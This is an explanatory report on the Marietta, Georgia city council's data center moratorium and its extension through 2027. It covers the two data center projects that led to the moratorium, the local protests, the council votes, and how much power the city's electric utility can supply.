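# The data center moratorium in Marietta, Georgia, through 2027

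## What did the Marietta City Council decide in November 2026?

On Thursday, November 12, 2026, the City Council of Marietta, Georgia, voted unanimously to extend its moratorium on new data center applications through 2027. A data center is a building, or part of one, that houses computer servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. A moratorium is a temporary halt on accepting or deciding a class of development applications. The current moratorium has been in force since July 2026 and expires on December 31, 2026. The extension runs from January 1 through December 31, 2027, according to *Marietta City Council unanimously extends data center moratorium through 2027* (2026), a report by the radio station 95.5 WSB from the morning after the vote.

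Some accounts say that the council "adopted" a moratorium that night, others that it extended one. In effect it was an extension, because there is no day between the two moratoriums on which a developer could file a new application. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Marietta extends data center moratorium through 2027* (2026) also describes it as an extension. WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta city extends data center moratorium through end of 2027* (2026) quotes city officials as saying that "this moratorium will immediately follow the moratorium currently in place", which suggests that it is formally a second measure. Counting from the first vote on July 8, 2026, the pause will have lasted a little under 18 months when it ends.

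The council's agenda that evening included a proposal to replace the pause with permanent limits on data centers. The council tabled the proposal, postponing a decision.

### The city and its council

Marietta is the seat of Cobb County, about 20 miles northwest of downtown Atlanta, and had about 61,000 residents at the 2020 census. A mayor and seven council members, one from each ward, govern it. The City of Marietta's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for January 14 show Mayor R. Steve Tumlin presiding over all seven members, with a city manager, a city attorney and a city clerk also present. The council decides zoning inside the city limits, and the county government decides it for unincorporated land, so Cobb County's pause on data centers is a separate decision. Marietta also owns its electric utility, Marietta Power, so it has an interest in data centers both as a seller of electricity and as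 a regulator of land.

The council usually meets at 7 p.m. on one Wednesday a month, but in November it met on Thursday the 12th, the day after Veterans Day. Legislation normally goes through three stages before a council meeting, on dates the City of Marietta publishes for the whole year. For the November meeting, the filing deadline was October 9, the committee meeting was October 27 and the agenda work session was November 9. A code change that followed this schedule would have been at city hall for about five weeks before the council considered it, which is relevant to residents' complaints about outreach at the meeting.

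### Data centers and the Atlanta market

In *Georgia data centers fill up as soon as they're built*, an Atlanta Journal-Constitution article, Hansen (2026) describes data centers as gigantic warehouses that store digital information and power artificial intelligence systems. Many are about as big as a regional mall. The servers run around the clock and use a lot of electricity, and many sites also use large amounts of water to cool them. Companies were building data centers for websites, business records and online storage long before the current wave of AI. Generative AI, which writes text or makes images on request, added a new and much more demanding use. Hansen dates Atlanta's rise as a data center market to the period after 2023, once products such as ChatGPT had reached the public.

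Developers and utilities measure a data center's size by its power demand in megawatts (MW). By one planning rule of thumb, one megawatt is enough for about 650 homes. A data center that planners now consider small draws around 50 MW, enough for about 32,500 homes. The one data center project that the council approved in 2026, a conversion of part of a storage building, is smaller, at 18 MW, or enough for about 11,700 homes.

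Metro Atlanta is the second-largest data center market in the United States, after Northern Virginia, according to figures Hansen cites from the real estate services firm CBRE. At the end of March 2026, only 1% of its data center space was vacant, compared with about a quarter of Atlanta's office space and a little under a tenth of its industrial space. Tenants had also leased most of the data centers still under construction. Mike Lash, an executive at CBRE, said a healthier market would have somewhat more vacancy, though still well below what is typical for offices or warehouses.

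The market's best-known growth figure covers an earlier period. Between April 2024 and March 2025, the region's leasable data center space more than quadrupled, growing by 313%. Chicago, in second place, grew by 52%. Lash called Atlanta's growth extraordinary and did not expect any major market to repeat it every year. He expects Atlanta to keep growing, but more slowly and at a pace that depends increasingly on where developers can get power.

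Marietta is a built-up city and an unlikely place for a mall-sized campus. But when there is almost no data center space to rent, developers can find small and awkward sites worth considering, which may partly explain why a storage building beside an interstate highway became a data center proposal.

### How the city controls what gets built

Marietta divides its land into zoning districts, and its zoning code lists the uses allowed in each. Three districts come up repeatedly in the data center dispute: Community Retail Commercial (CRC), light industrial, and heavy industrial. An owner who wants a use that the district does not allow can ask the council for a rezoning, which changes the allowed uses on that property alone.

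The storage building at 1155 Powers Ferry Place, on about 10.7 acres in the CRC district, is an example of a case in which the council's decision would apply to only one property. According to the City of Marietta's *Rezoning Application Analysis* (2026), the owner asked to keep the CRC zoning and add one use, "data infrastructure facility", in order to convert the existing site and building. The planning commission was scheduled to hear the request on July 1 and the council on July 8. The council tabled the case on July 8 and rescheduled it for August 12.

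A code amendment, by contrast, changes the text of the zoning code for the whole city. The proposal that the council tabled in November was a code amendment. It also relied on special land use permits, which the council may grant, refuse or attach conditions to case by case, even where the zoning district allows the use. A developer who already owned land in the right district would still have needed the council's approval.

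A moratorium suspends all of this for a time. Local governments use one when they suspect that their rules don't fit a new kind of development and want to rewrite them before the next application arrives. Milton, another city in metro Atlanta, passed one for data centers in June 2026, and its city attorney, Ken Jarrard, told the council that such a pause would not be unusual for a local government with zoning power. Marietta's extension alone is twelve times as long as Milton's first pause, which lasted 30 days and could be extended by further votes, according to City of Milton's *Council enacts 30-day moratorium on data center-related applications* (2026).

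Marietta gave much the same reason for its first pause. In July, 95.5 WSB's *Marietta pauses new data center applications through end of year* (2026) reported that the purpose was to review the city's zoning policies and the possible effects of data centers. On that understanding, the pause was meant to lead to a code amendment, and the November agenda included one.

### The proposal on the agenda

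On the morning of the meeting, 95.5 WSB's *As Georgia communities restrict data centers, one city considers lifting its ban* (2026) described a proposed amendment that the council might adopt that evening. The amendment would have lifted the moratorium, limited data centers to heavy industrial land and required a special land use permit for each one.

Tumlin defended the proposal as the more protective option. An applicant would have had to prove to the council that its project would not endanger adjacent homes or hotels, and the mayor thought that giving the council this discretion would probably make a data center harder to approve. He also said that the rules would keep data centers away from schools and churches. Even if the city lifted the pause, he said, a data center of 250 to 500 MW was "really off the table" because the city's utility cannot support a project above 20 MW. He wanted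 the city to define data centers in its rules and move on.

Chuck Clay, a lawyer for the developer of the 18 MW project, also liked the idea. He told 95.5 WSB that he hoped the proposal would "alleviate fears, whether grounded or ungrounded". His client already had its approval by then, so the new limits would have mostly affected later developers.

People who were worried about data centers preferred the extension to the proposed rules, which the mayor presented as strict. The extension is stricter for 2027, because no new application can go forward anywhere in the city that year. Under the proposal, a developer with heavy industrial land could have applied as soon as the new rules took effect, and the council would have decided each case at its discretion. But the extension doesn't change the zoning code. If the council does nothing further, the old rules will apply again on January 1,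 2028, without the limits the proposal would have added.

If the council had only tabled the proposed amendment, the first pause would have expired on December 31, 2026, and developers could have applied under the existing code the next day. To prevent new applications without passing the amendment, the council had to extend the pause.

The July pause was in force when the council members voted, and it stayed in force. 95.5 WSB described the result as the council reversing course, but the council reversed only the direction of the agenda.

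### What council members and residents said

Council members said they wanted the extension so they would have more time to consider the issue and collect public feedback. One member said it would let the mayor and council "continue gathering information" and hear from constituents. Another spoke about public trust, saying that people who feel their local government does not represent them get angry, whether or not its decisions are good for them. 95.5 WSB did not name either speaker.

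The second remark is about how the city had handled the matter, not whether data centers are harmful. Several residents who spoke thanked the council for the extension but criticized how it had conducted the discussions. They asked for more transparency and community involvement, and one said that outreach was the council's job: "the people shouldn't be having to ask you; you should be asking them."

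Opponents already had this complaint in June, before the first moratorium. A group of them planned to speak at a council meeting that had nothing about data centers on its agenda, because they felt that the city had not heard enough from neighbors about earlier proposals. The council disagreed and pointed to town halls it had already held on regulating data centers, WSB-TV reported at the time. Even after town halls on the general subject, a plan to end the moratorium seven weeks before it was due to expire may well have surprised people.

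It is unclear how much the seven members agree on beyond the need for more time. Their July vote for the first pause was also unanimous, according to Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Marietta City Council tables approval of new data center* (2026). But they split in August on an actual project, approving the conversion of the storage building by 5 votes to 2, according to East Cobb News' *Marietta City Council approves data center off Delk Road*. Unanimous support for a delay is weak evidence of what the council will do when it ends, because members who would approve a data center on the right terms and members who would reject any data center can both vote for more time.

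### Which applications the extension covers

The public descriptions of the extension all give its scope as new data center applications, in nearly the same words. Read plainly, that covers a request filed during 2027 to build a data center or convert a building into one. The descriptions include no size limit, so a 5 MW project would have to wait just as a 500 MW project would. The extension does not affect data centers already in operation, because they are not applying for approval.

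Atlanta Community Press Collective reported that the July pause did not apply to the Powers Ferry Place application, which was already before the council. It is not clear whether the extension restates that exemption. This may matter little, since the council has already granted the rezoning. It could matter more if a developer later asks to enlarge an approved project or change its terms, because the city would have to decide whether the request counts as a new application.

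The term "data center" could also cause trouble. The owner at Powers Ferry Place applied for a "data infrastructure facility", and many hospitals, banks and offices have server rooms that hold the same equipment but that nobody would call data centers. The city needs a definition that distinguishes the two. Tumlin had presented the November proposal partly as a way to define the use, but the council tabled it, postponing the definition along with the rest of the proposal.

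## Which projects led to the moratorium, and does it stop them?

Two projects led to the moratorium, and it stops neither of them. One is a large data center campus planned for 1751 Bells Ferry Road, where the council rezoned about 31 acres in June 2025. The other would convert part of a self-storage building at 1155 Powers Ferry Place into an 18 MW data center, which the council approved in August 2026. Atlanta Community Press Collective reported at the time that the July moratorium exempted both projects. The November extension should not affect them either, because both owners already have their rezonings.

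The main obstacle at Bells Ferry Road is that the developer has no agreement to buy electricity. At Powers Ferry Place, the owner has to meet a list of binding conditions that the council attached to its approval.

### The Bells Ferry Road rezoning

The Bells Ferry Road site is mostly undeveloped land beside Interstate 75, with a cell tower in the middle and five billboards along the highway. The plan includes two buildings of 213,600 and 133,600 square feet (347,200 in total), a four-acre electrical substation and a stormwater pond, according to WSB-TV's *Marietta City Council approves plan for 31-acre data center*. The developer is Grind Capital Group, an Atlanta real estate investment firm that also operates as MMM Acquisitions LLC. The Georgia Sun's *Not in My Backyard* (2026) reported that each building would have two stories but stand 105 feet high, taller than a typical eight-story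 building.

The campus would draw about 108 MW. The developer's attorney compared that to the demand of 80,000 homes, while the rule of thumb of 650 homes per megawatt gives about 70,000. The published figures for the two buildings, 48 MW and 24 MW, total only 72 MW. *GrindCap Marietta DC-1*, in the directory Data Center Map, labels these as IT load, the power the servers use. The other 36 MW is probably for cooling, electrical losses and spare capacity. If so, 108 MW is the better measure of what a utility would have to supply.

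The case for the rezoning was mostly financial. Kevin Moore, a land-use attorney, told the council that the project would employ 40 people and bring in more than $70 million in tax revenue. The revenue figure is the developer's estimate and is hard to judge without knowing how many years it covers, but city staff agreed that the campus could produce considerable tax revenue for the city and its school system. The developer also offered to pay for the substation so that Marietta Power's customers would not have to.

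Staff were more worried about the neighbors. One residential development, Greenhouse, was under construction near the site, and another, Barrington Overlook, was already there. Staff wrote that variances, which are exceptions to the ordinary limits on a property, "should be strongly discouraged" this close to homes when they involve setbacks, landscape buffers, building height or tree density. They also thought the plan needed more variances than it appeared to. At the council meeting, Andre Sims, who represents Ward 6, asked about heat from the buildings, and the developer acknowledged there would be a lot. Sims still voted yes, as did everyone else. The city did not require an independent environmental or health study before the vote.

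The council voted 7-0 to change the zoning from CRC to light industrial. It also approved a permit to move the cell tower, according to Hoodline's *Marietta Neighbors Go to War Over 108MW Data Center Next Door* (2026), an AI-assisted article that cites the council's minutes.

The Georgia Sun gives the date as June 17, 2025, but June 11 is almost certainly right. The City of Marietta's *City Council to Meet June 9th and June 11th* (2025) put the regular monthly meeting on Wednesday, June 11. June 17 was a Tuesday, and a later city notice, *City Council to Meet June 25th* (2025), announced only committee meetings for the rest of the month. The city's minutes also show the date they were produced, often weeks after the meeting, and someone may have mistaken that for the meeting date.

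A reader who claimed to have attended every meeting on the case also gave the date as June 11, in a comment under East Cobb News' *Citizens to protest forthcoming Bells Ferry Road data center* (2026). According to this reader, the planning commission tabled the case once in May 2025 and later recommended it 7-0. The reader said the approval required the operator to pay Marietta Power the market rate plus 3%, use closed-loop cooling (which recirculates the same fluid), and lower the ground by about 60 feet so that the buildings would not rise above the adjacent townhomes. If those conditions are in the rezoning, they address some of the main objections to the project. However, the comment is weak evidence because it is anonymous and the reader was plainly arguing for one side.

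### The power talks and the June protest

A year after the vote, nobody had started building. In early June 2026, the city said there was no active data center project on the land and no agreement with Marietta Power. The original proposal, for up to 100 MW, had fallen through. More recent talks had been about 60 MW or less, and "even those conversations have stalled", according to the city's statement in East Cobb News' *Citizens urge Marietta City Council to scuttle data center*. A 60 MW project would be three times the limit the mayor gave in November.

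Opposition to the project also took off at this time. Protests against AI data centers were growing around the country. Cobb County had paused new applications on unincorporated land in February. In early May, someone reported the Bells Ferry Road property to an online map of data centers run by the environmental activist Erin Brockovich. A group calling itself "Not For Us — Cobb County" set up a website against the project but did not identify its members.

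The website advertised a public hearing before the council on June 10 and asked people to wear red in support of a permanent ban. The city replied, correctly, that it had scheduled no hearing, town hall or discussion item on data centers for that night, and it complained of misinformation. Some news reports, including The Georgia Sun's, repeated the website's error. But as people pointed out on the city's Facebook page, residents may raise any subject during the public comment period, and the protesters used it to talk about data centers.

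Dozens of opponents filled City Hall on June 10. People outside chanted "Not for us!" loudly enough to interrupt the meeting, according to WSB-TV's *Marietta City Council faces opposition over data center plans* (2026). Many of the younger activists, including State Rep. Gabriel Sanchez, had ties to the Democratic Socialists of America. Sanchez, a Democrat from Smyrna whose district includes a small part of Marietta, asked the council to put something else on the land. Sam Foster, who narrowly lost the 2025 election to Mayor Tumlin, also spoke against the project.

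The Cobb County Democratic Party had backed the protest two days earlier in its *CCDC Statement on the Bells Ferry Data Center* (2026). The party argued that the campus would rely on county infrastructure, that residents might have to pay the operator's costs, and that such projects employ few local people and bring the community almost nothing. The point about jobs is consistent with the developer's own figure of 40, but the claim about community benefit is harder to reconcile with the staff's view of the tax revenue.

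Perry Barrett, who lives near the site, brought a petition and asked for a moratorium on data centers until the city had completed an environmental impact study. The council members did not respond that evening. Four weeks later they passed a moratorium, but it did not cover the land near Barrett's home.

Tracy Stevenson, a Marietta resident who claimed to be neither for nor against a data center, said the protesters had their facts wrong because there was no deal and the 2025 approval was not about AI. This is a fair point about the state of the project but a weaker reason for residents to stay quiet. A city has the most freedom to refuse a data center at the rezoning stage, and if residents wait until a developer has signed a power contract, the council may have much less left to decide.

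The protesters' best argument was that the site's neighbors had not known what the council was deciding. Diana Martin, who lives nearby and belongs to no political group, had learned of the approval only recently. JoAnne Cheek, a 30-year resident of the area, told WSB-TV that the city had not advertised it enough. The city answered that the rezoning followed public notice, public comment and a two-and-a-half-hour town hall. But the East Cobb News reader who defended the council dated a town hall on data centers to December 2025 or January 2026, about six months after the vote. If the city meant that town hall, it came too late to affect the rezoning.

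### The Prime Storage application

The city already had an application for the second project when protesters came to city hall on June 10, though few of them seem to have known about it. Prime Storage had applied on May 19, 2026, to put a data center in its self-storage facility on Powers Ferry Place, off Delk Road. The public copy of the application had the company's name blacked out. DSA organizer Aujé Herndon heard about the plan only a week before the planning commission voted, according to Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Proposed data center on Powers Ferry Place in Marietta faces backlash*.

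Prime Storage belongs to Prime Group Holdings, a real estate private equity company based in Saratoga Springs, New York. In April 2026, Prime Group announced plans to develop data centers across its properties in dense urban and suburban areas. The Marietta application therefore looks like an early part of a national plan, although the company presented it mainly as a service to local users.

Prime Storage called the project "mission critical" infrastructure for police, hospitals, emergency services and nearby businesses. Its attorney, Parks Huff, argued that the area had a problem with latency, the delay between a request for data and the response. Nearby servers would shorten the delay, which could matter for uses such as traffic signals and medical care. Sanchez was not convinced, because the site is next to a data center that dates from 2018. The shortage of data center space around Atlanta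 probably better explains the demand for a second one.

East Cobb News described the project in July as a 12 MW data center that could later expand to 18 MW. The servers would take up 21,570 square feet, which the company put at 22% of the building. Electrical and cooling rooms would need another 15,365 square feet, and offices 6,317. The total is 43,252 square feet, which is about 40% of the building by the company's estimate, or nearly half if the building has 90,000 square feet, as news reports say. The rest would remain self-storage.

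The company stressed that it would keep the existing building and add only limited equipment outside, but city staff noted that most of the outdoor rows of storage units would be torn down to make room for that equipment. The neighbors include the Elme Apartments to the northeast and a Rodeway Inn to the south. Two nearby subdivisions, Tuxedo Estates and Sun Valley Estates, are outside the city limits, so their residents can speak at council meetings but cannot vote in council elections.

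### The staff finding

Marietta's long-range comprehensive plan sets out what kind of development the city wants in each area. It designates the Powers Ferry Place property as a Regional Activity Center, meant for medium- and high-intensity offices and commerce. According to the city's analysis of the case, staff concluded that the request did not fit the plan because a data center works more like an industrial plant, with large machinery, a constant demand for electricity and an outdoor equipment area.

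East Cobb News' *Marietta to hear data center proposal off Delk Road* reported before the first hearing that city staff had made no recommendation either way on the data center. But several opponents took the staff analysis as a recommendation to reject the project. One resident wrote to the council that the city's own planners had "explicitly recommended a total denial". Jean Allred of Marietta Blue Ladies United, a progressive group that was organizing against the project, more accurately called the analysis "overwhelmingly not supportive".

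Staff also criticized Prime Storage for promising quiet enclosures and closed-loop cooling without giving the city technical specifications, and for leaving the expected water use blank. The zoning code had no data center standards to check the design against. Staff thought the existing storage business was a viable use of the property, so the owner could not easily argue that it needed the change. But they expected very little traffic, found more than enough parking and identified no further burden on public services.

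The planning commission, which advises the council, voted 4 to 3 on July 1 to recommend approval. Several dozen people came to object, some of them still thinking of Bells Ferry Road. Don Barth, who lives near the storage building, was open to the idea but wanted more information and thought the site was too close to homes. Sanchez saw the narrow vote as progress, since earlier data centers had passed unanimously.

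### The vote for a moratorium on July 8

One week later, on July 8, the council took up the moratorium and the Prime Storage application at the same meeting. It first voted unanimously to approve the moratorium, which was to run through the end of the year. A little over two hours later, it voted 7-0 to table the Prime Storage case until August 12. "We just want to make sure we're doing the right thing," Tumlin said of the pause, according to East Cobb News' *Marietta delays data center request; issues moratorium*.

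The moratorium therefore covered only future applications and, whatever the council's reasons, left out the two data centers that people had come to protest. Prime Storage's application was already pending, and the Bells Ferry Road rezoning was nearly 13 months old. Applying a new moratorium to cases like these raises legal questions about owners' rights that do not arise with future applicants.

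95.5 WSB reported that the council acted "following opposition from residents", and the timing supports this. In June, protesters had asked for a moratorium, and Allred's group had also asked for one before the July meeting. The crowd on July 8 was too large for the building, so people stood at the windows. The city had put up barriers around the chamber. Police warned some of those chanting that more noise could lead to a misdemeanor charge, but arrested no one.

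Chuck Clay, a former state senator, made the most direct case for Prime Storage. He told the council that Marietta's utility had electricity to sell and his client was ready to buy it. He said the city would only have to "flip the switch" to earn millions of dollars. He also compared the project to the city's earlier bets on its future, such as turning an old airfield into what became a military air base.

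Opponents talked mostly about pollution, noise and electricity rates. Chris Conley, a former NFL player who lives less than four miles from the site, told the council that one of his daughters has respiratory problems. He supported the moratorium and thought the council was moving too quickly on rezonings. John Mendoza, from Sun Valley Estates, read out the staff's finding that the city had no rules for data centers and asked why the council was considering one. This was probably the strongest objection anyone raised that night, because the council had just stopped accepting applications to study its zoning rules and was about to judge an application under those same rules.

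The council members mostly wanted to know about noise. Cheryl Richardson of Ward 1 asked to hear from a sound engineer before voting. When the audience applauded, she warned them not to assume she was against the project. Prime Storage's representatives offered a sound barrier, enclosed generators and a 10-foot fence designed to reduce noise. They also agreed to limits of 60 decibels during the day and 50 at night.

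Some activists were unimpressed by the delay. Taylor Arnold called it pandering and expected the council to approve the project in August. Foster also predicted approval. He thought the developer had kept the project small to get a data center approved without the backlash a larger one would provoke.

### The August 12 approval

As they had expected, the council approved the rezoning on August 12, by 5 votes to 2, after more than two hours of comment and debate. Joseph Goldstein, whose Ward 7 includes the site, made the motion. Sims, Jason Waters, Anderson and Kent voted with Goldstein, and Richardson and Daniel Gaddis of Ward 3 voted against.

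East Cobb News reported these stipulations:

- constant monitoring of the data center site
- an independent sound study to measure noise levels
- compliance with the city's existing noise limits
- silencing of the coolers and generators
- no other data centers at Prime Storage's other facilities in Marietta

The last of these may matter most in the long run. Prime Group wants to put data centers in many of its storage properties, and the stipulation bars them from its other Marietta locations. Unlike the moratorium, the stipulation has no reported end date.

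One noise stipulation requires the company to obey the city's existing limits for residential property, which are 65 decibels during the day and 60 at night. The company had agreed to 60 and 50 in July, so this stipulation is weaker than its earlier offer unless Goldstein's long motion also includes the lower figures. The approval is also conditional on an independent study, so the council voted before it had the results. Richardson had "a lot of problems" with the study the company had supplied, particularly because it did not cover what would happen with several backup generators running at once. Huff replied that this had happened only twice in the last couple of years at the data center next door, for a few hours. That is reassuring if the two sites are similar, but it does not measure the equipment at the new site.

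Huff also said that Prime Storage would accept a stipulation that the data center not connect to the city's water and electricity systems. Only a month earlier, Clay had told the same council that the company was ready to buy the city's power, and had presented this as the main benefit to Marietta. If the stipulation became binding, it would remove the fear that the project would strain the city's utilities, but the city would lose the millions of dollars that Clay had promised from electricity sales. East Cobb News did not include the offer in its list of stipulations, and it is unclear whether the council adopted it or where else the company would get 18 MW.

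Supporters were better organized in August than in July. The Cobb Chamber of Commerce sent people, and Dana Johnson, who leads its economic development arm, compared the data center to any other infrastructure that the city controls. Robert Moser, chief executive of Prime Storage, told the council that a medical emergency involving his mother had led him to the idea. He estimated that the data center could attract nearly 50 companies and 1,500 jobs to the area over the next decade. Those jobs would be at other businesses nearby, while the data center itself would have a small staff. Nobody seems to have tested his estimate.

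Moser and others also insisted that the project was not the kind of AI data center that people were protesting elsewhere. One supporter told WSB-TV (2026) that it was not a data center at all, because it would not store data, and Clay had earlier called it a "transmission of information center". These descriptions are hard to defend, since the project is a room full of servers and the company's own application repeatedly used the word "data". Prime Storage may well not plan to run AI systems there, but none of the reported stipulations prevents it from renting the space to someone who does.

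The opposition came largely from local branches of the DSA and from Democratic groups and candidates. State Rep. Mary Frances Williams, a Marietta Democrat who had held her own town hall on data centers, thought the company had not answered her concerns. Opponents were also suspicious of four blacked-out pages in the agenda materials. Police escorted one man out after he asked about them, and he did not get an answer. The pages may have contained ordinary security or business information. But residents had been complaining for two months that they couldn't find out what the city was considering, and an unexplained redaction was bound to make that worse.

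When the vote went against them, some of the audience chanted "Vote them out!" The next day Shelia Edwards, a Democrat running for the state commission that regulates utilities, questioned whether the council really had no way to delay the project further. The council had already delayed it once, by a month. The members who voted yes evidently thought conditions would work better than another delay, at least for a project of this size.

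### What each project may still build

Prime Storage may convert part of its building into a data center of up to 18 MW, as long as it meets the stipulations. The project still has to go through permitting, where the city will check the design details. Staff had already listed some of those details, including fire protection, a certificate for the small part of the site in a floodplain, and a ban on permanent structures over a sewer line that crosses the property. After the August vote, it was unclear when construction would begin.

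At Bells Ferry Road, the light industrial zoning remains in place and the developer can still pursue the campus. Before putting up the buildings, it would need permits, grading and utility work, including the new substation. Above all, it would need electricity. If staff were right about the plans, it would also need variances that they had advised the city not to grant. *Grindcap*, an entry in the commercial directory Baxtel, lists the larger building as planned for 2027 but "In Doubt", its label for projects facing regulatory or community opposition, and records no permits for it as of 2026. The directory is weaker evidence than the city's own permit records, but the entry fits what the city said in June.

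The stalled power talks also make the project's future uncertain. If the developer comes back with a much smaller project, it might fit within the existing rezoning and need only permits. If the new design requires the council to change the rezoning terms, the moratorium might delay the project until 2028. The developer could also give up on data centers and look for another light industrial use.

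Opponents have asked the council to reverse the Bells Ferry Road rezoning, which the moratorium does not do by itself. The council could try, but it would need a separate zoning action, and the owner might claim a vested right to proceed under the current rules.

Prime Storage's application formally claimed that the existing zoning deprived it of property without due process or just compensation. The company could have used that claim in a lawsuit if the council had refused its request, but the council approved the request. Any challenge would now be more likely to come from opponents, and it is unclear whether anyone has gone to court over either project since August.

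## How much power can Marietta supply, and who would pay?

Marietta Power can probably serve a data center of about 20 MW, and it has discussed serving larger ones if the developer pays for a new substation. A 250 MW data center would use more than twice as much electricity as all of the utility's current customers combined. The best-documented data center customer paid for its equipment in advance, so the main risk to other customers' bills is the cost of the electricity, which depends on the terms of each contract.

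### How Marietta Power works

The city created the utility in 1906 to supply low-cost electricity to Marietta and Cobb County, according to the *Power* page on the city's website. The utility had 47,576 electric customers in the fiscal year that ended on June 30, 2025. Each customer is an account, which may be a household, a shop or a hospital. The Marietta Board of Lights and Water oversees the utility and the city's water and sewer systems. The City of Marietta's *Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Comprehensive Financial Report* (2025) lists Mayor Tumlin as chairman of the seven-member board and Council member Cheryl Richardson as a member.

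Marietta Power distributes electricity but buys it wholesale. Contracts that run until about 2056 require it to buy all its electricity except federal power from the Municipal Electric Authority of Georgia, or MEAG Power, a public body that supplies city utilities around the state. MEAG Power sets its prices to cover its costs, and Marietta has pledged its taxing power to pay what it owes. The city bought $65.3 million of electricity under these contracts in fiscal 2025. Tumlin has served on MEAG Power's board, so he should know more about electricity supply than most mayors.

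The annual report lists total sales of 986 million kilowatt-hours, which works out to an average load of about 113 MW, but it doesn't give the peak load, the highest demand at any one time. Demand in Georgia is well above average on hot afternoons and cold mornings. If Marietta's average is 50% to 60% of its peak, a common range for a utility with many homes, the peak is roughly 190 to 225 MW.

The utility also helps pay for the rest of the city government. In fiscal 2025 the combined electric and water fund transferred $17.6 million to the general fund, which covers police, fire protection and parks. The city says the transfer is meant to avoid property tax increases. For fiscal 2026, the City of Marietta's *FY2026 Budget Summary* (2025) puts the transfer at $15.5 million, or 19.7% of the general fund. That is more than the $12.7 million the city expected from real estate taxes. The proposed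 general fund for fiscal 2027 is slightly larger, at $80.9 million, according to the Cobb County Courier's *Marietta sets public hearings on $433.2 million FY2027 proposed budget* (2026). A few million dollars a year from a new electricity customer would be a noticeable addition to a fund of that size.

### How much electricity would an 18 MW data center use?

A data center running at 18 MW around the clock would use 157,680 megawatt-hours a year, or 16% of the electricity Marietta Power sold in fiscal 2025. The utility's largest customer, Wellstar's hospital, used less than half as much, about 71,800 megawatt-hours. Even at the initial 12 MW, Prime Storage's project could use more than the hospital does.

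Actual use would be lower than these figures because data centers seldom run at their full rated power all year. Marietta Power probably already supplies one data center. American Tower, which owns data centers as well as cell towers, ranked third among its customers in fiscal 2025 with about 20,600 megawatt-hours, an average of 2.3 MW. Cell towers alone would be unlikely to use that much.

Comparisons with homes are common but less reliable. The rule of thumb of 650 homes per megawatt comes from Benoît's presentation for the regional water planning district, *Data Center Trends in Georgia and Considerations for Local Communities*. The Bells Ferry Road attorney's comparison implies a higher ratio. Prince William County's *JLARC Report Summary* (2024), about a study by the Virginia legislature's audit commission, gives a much lower ratio, equating 5,050 MW with 2 million households, or about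 396 per megawatt.

| Source of the ratio | Homes per MW | Homes for 18 MW | Homes for 108 MW | Implied use per home (MWh a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bells Ferry Road attorney | 741 | 13,300 | 80,000 | 11.8 |
| Benoît | 650 | 11,700 | 70,200 | 13.5 |
| Prince William County | 396 | 7,100 | 42,800 | 22.1 |

The ratios differ mostly because they are based on different kinds of homes. A megawatt supplies more homes when each uses less electricity, and an apartment with gas heat uses far less than a large house with electric heat. The Virginia figure implies so much electricity per household that it may reflect what homes draw at peak times, when heating or cooling is running, and not their yearly average. The Bells Ferry Road attorney chose a higher number of homes than the water district's ratio would give, even though an attorney who wants a project to sound small has a reason to prefer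 a low number.

A single 108 MW customer running at full load all year would have used about 946,000 megawatt-hours, equal to 96% of Marietta Power's total sales. That would have nearly doubled the amount of electricity the city has to buy.

### Is 20 MW really the limit?

Tumlin's two statements in November deserve different levels of confidence. There is little reason to doubt his statement that the city's utility cannot supply 250 to 500 MW. Even 250 MW exceeds the estimated peak demand of the whole system. The two newest reactors at Plant Vogtle, the nuclear power station in eastern Georgia, provide up to 500 MW in total to the communities that MEAG Power supplies, and a single 500 MW customer in Marietta could use all of it.

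The 20 MW limit is harder to reconcile with the city's earlier talks about Bells Ferry Road, which covered 100 MW and then 60 MW. The city would have had no reason to discuss those amounts if the utility couldn't serve more than 20 MW. When it announced that the talks had stalled, it didn't tell residents that 60 MW was impossible.

Marietta Power may also have been preparing to serve a data center slightly above the limit. In December 2025, utility staff told the board about a customer whose site could eventually receive up to 24 MW, according to Citizen Portal's *Marietta utility board moves $1.04 million advance from data center* (2025). An AI system wrote that summary from a recording of the meeting, so the number could be wrong. But the summary fits with the city's annual report, which said that a new data center would come online in fiscal 2026.

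The most likely cause of a limit of about 20 MW is the local substations and lines. Substations lower the voltage of electricity from the transmission system for delivery to customers. Marietta Power had 24 distribution stations in fiscal 2025, each carrying an average load of less than 5 MW. A new 20 MW customer would add more than four times that load at a single point. The utility might be able to manage this with some upgrades, but a 60 or 100 MW customer would need its own substation, which the plan for Bells Ferry Road included.

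A shortage of electricity under the MEAG contracts seems a less likely explanation at this size. Marietta Power sold 1,043 million kilowatt-hours in fiscal 2018, about 6% more than in 2025, so its existing customers have not been using up its supply. In December 2025 the utility's general manager asked for approval to take a credit from MEAG's "off-system" sales, meaning sales to buyers other than its member cities. This suggests MEAG has power to spare at least some of the time, though perhaps not on the hottest days, when it matters most. For a 100 MW customer, the supply contract could be as much of an obstacle as the substation.

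The limit may also be partly a policy. Tumlin did not explain it in his interview with 95.5 WSB, and he may have meant the largest project the utility would serve without major construction. If so, 20 MW fairly describes the present system. The limit could still change, because a developer could pay to expand the system or a future board could decide to serve a larger customer. Residents who want a size limit would be safer with one in the zoning code.

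### What the limit means for AI data centers

Marietta Power is far too small to supply the largest AI data centers. Some proposed data centers exceed 1,000 MW, according to Benoît. A 1,000 MW site would use about nine times as much electricity as all of Marietta Power's current customers combined. Companies build on this scale mainly to train AI models or to serve very large numbers of users from one place.

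An 18 or 20 MW data center could still run AI systems. Once a company has trained a model, it can answer users' requests with far fewer servers than it needed for training, and placing those servers near users reduces delays. So the power limit would keep out a giant AI campus, but not necessarily a smaller "AI data center" of the kind some residents fear.

It would also have very little effect on AI growth in the region. Metro Atlanta added 705.8 MW of data center capacity in 2024, 76% more than in 2023, according to the Georgia Municipal Association's *Meeting Focuses on Georgia's Data Center Growth*. Prime Storage's project would equal less than 3% of that.

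### Who pays for new equipment?

Marietta Power installs, owns and maintains the main distribution lines in commercial and industrial areas, while ordinary commercial customers are responsible for any underground line from there to their building, according to the City of Marietta's *Builders & Developers* page. If the utility applied only those rules to a data center, it could have to pay for a lot of equipment that serves one customer.

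In practice, the utility seems to ask large customers to pay first. A data center customer had already paid $1,044,539 when, in December 2025, the board moved the money into accounts the utility could spend on a transformer and related work. Staff explained that the customer pays the projected cost before construction starts, and the council then approved the change to the utility's budget. The audited accounts for fiscal 2025 also show $4.0 million in developer contributions toward a substation.

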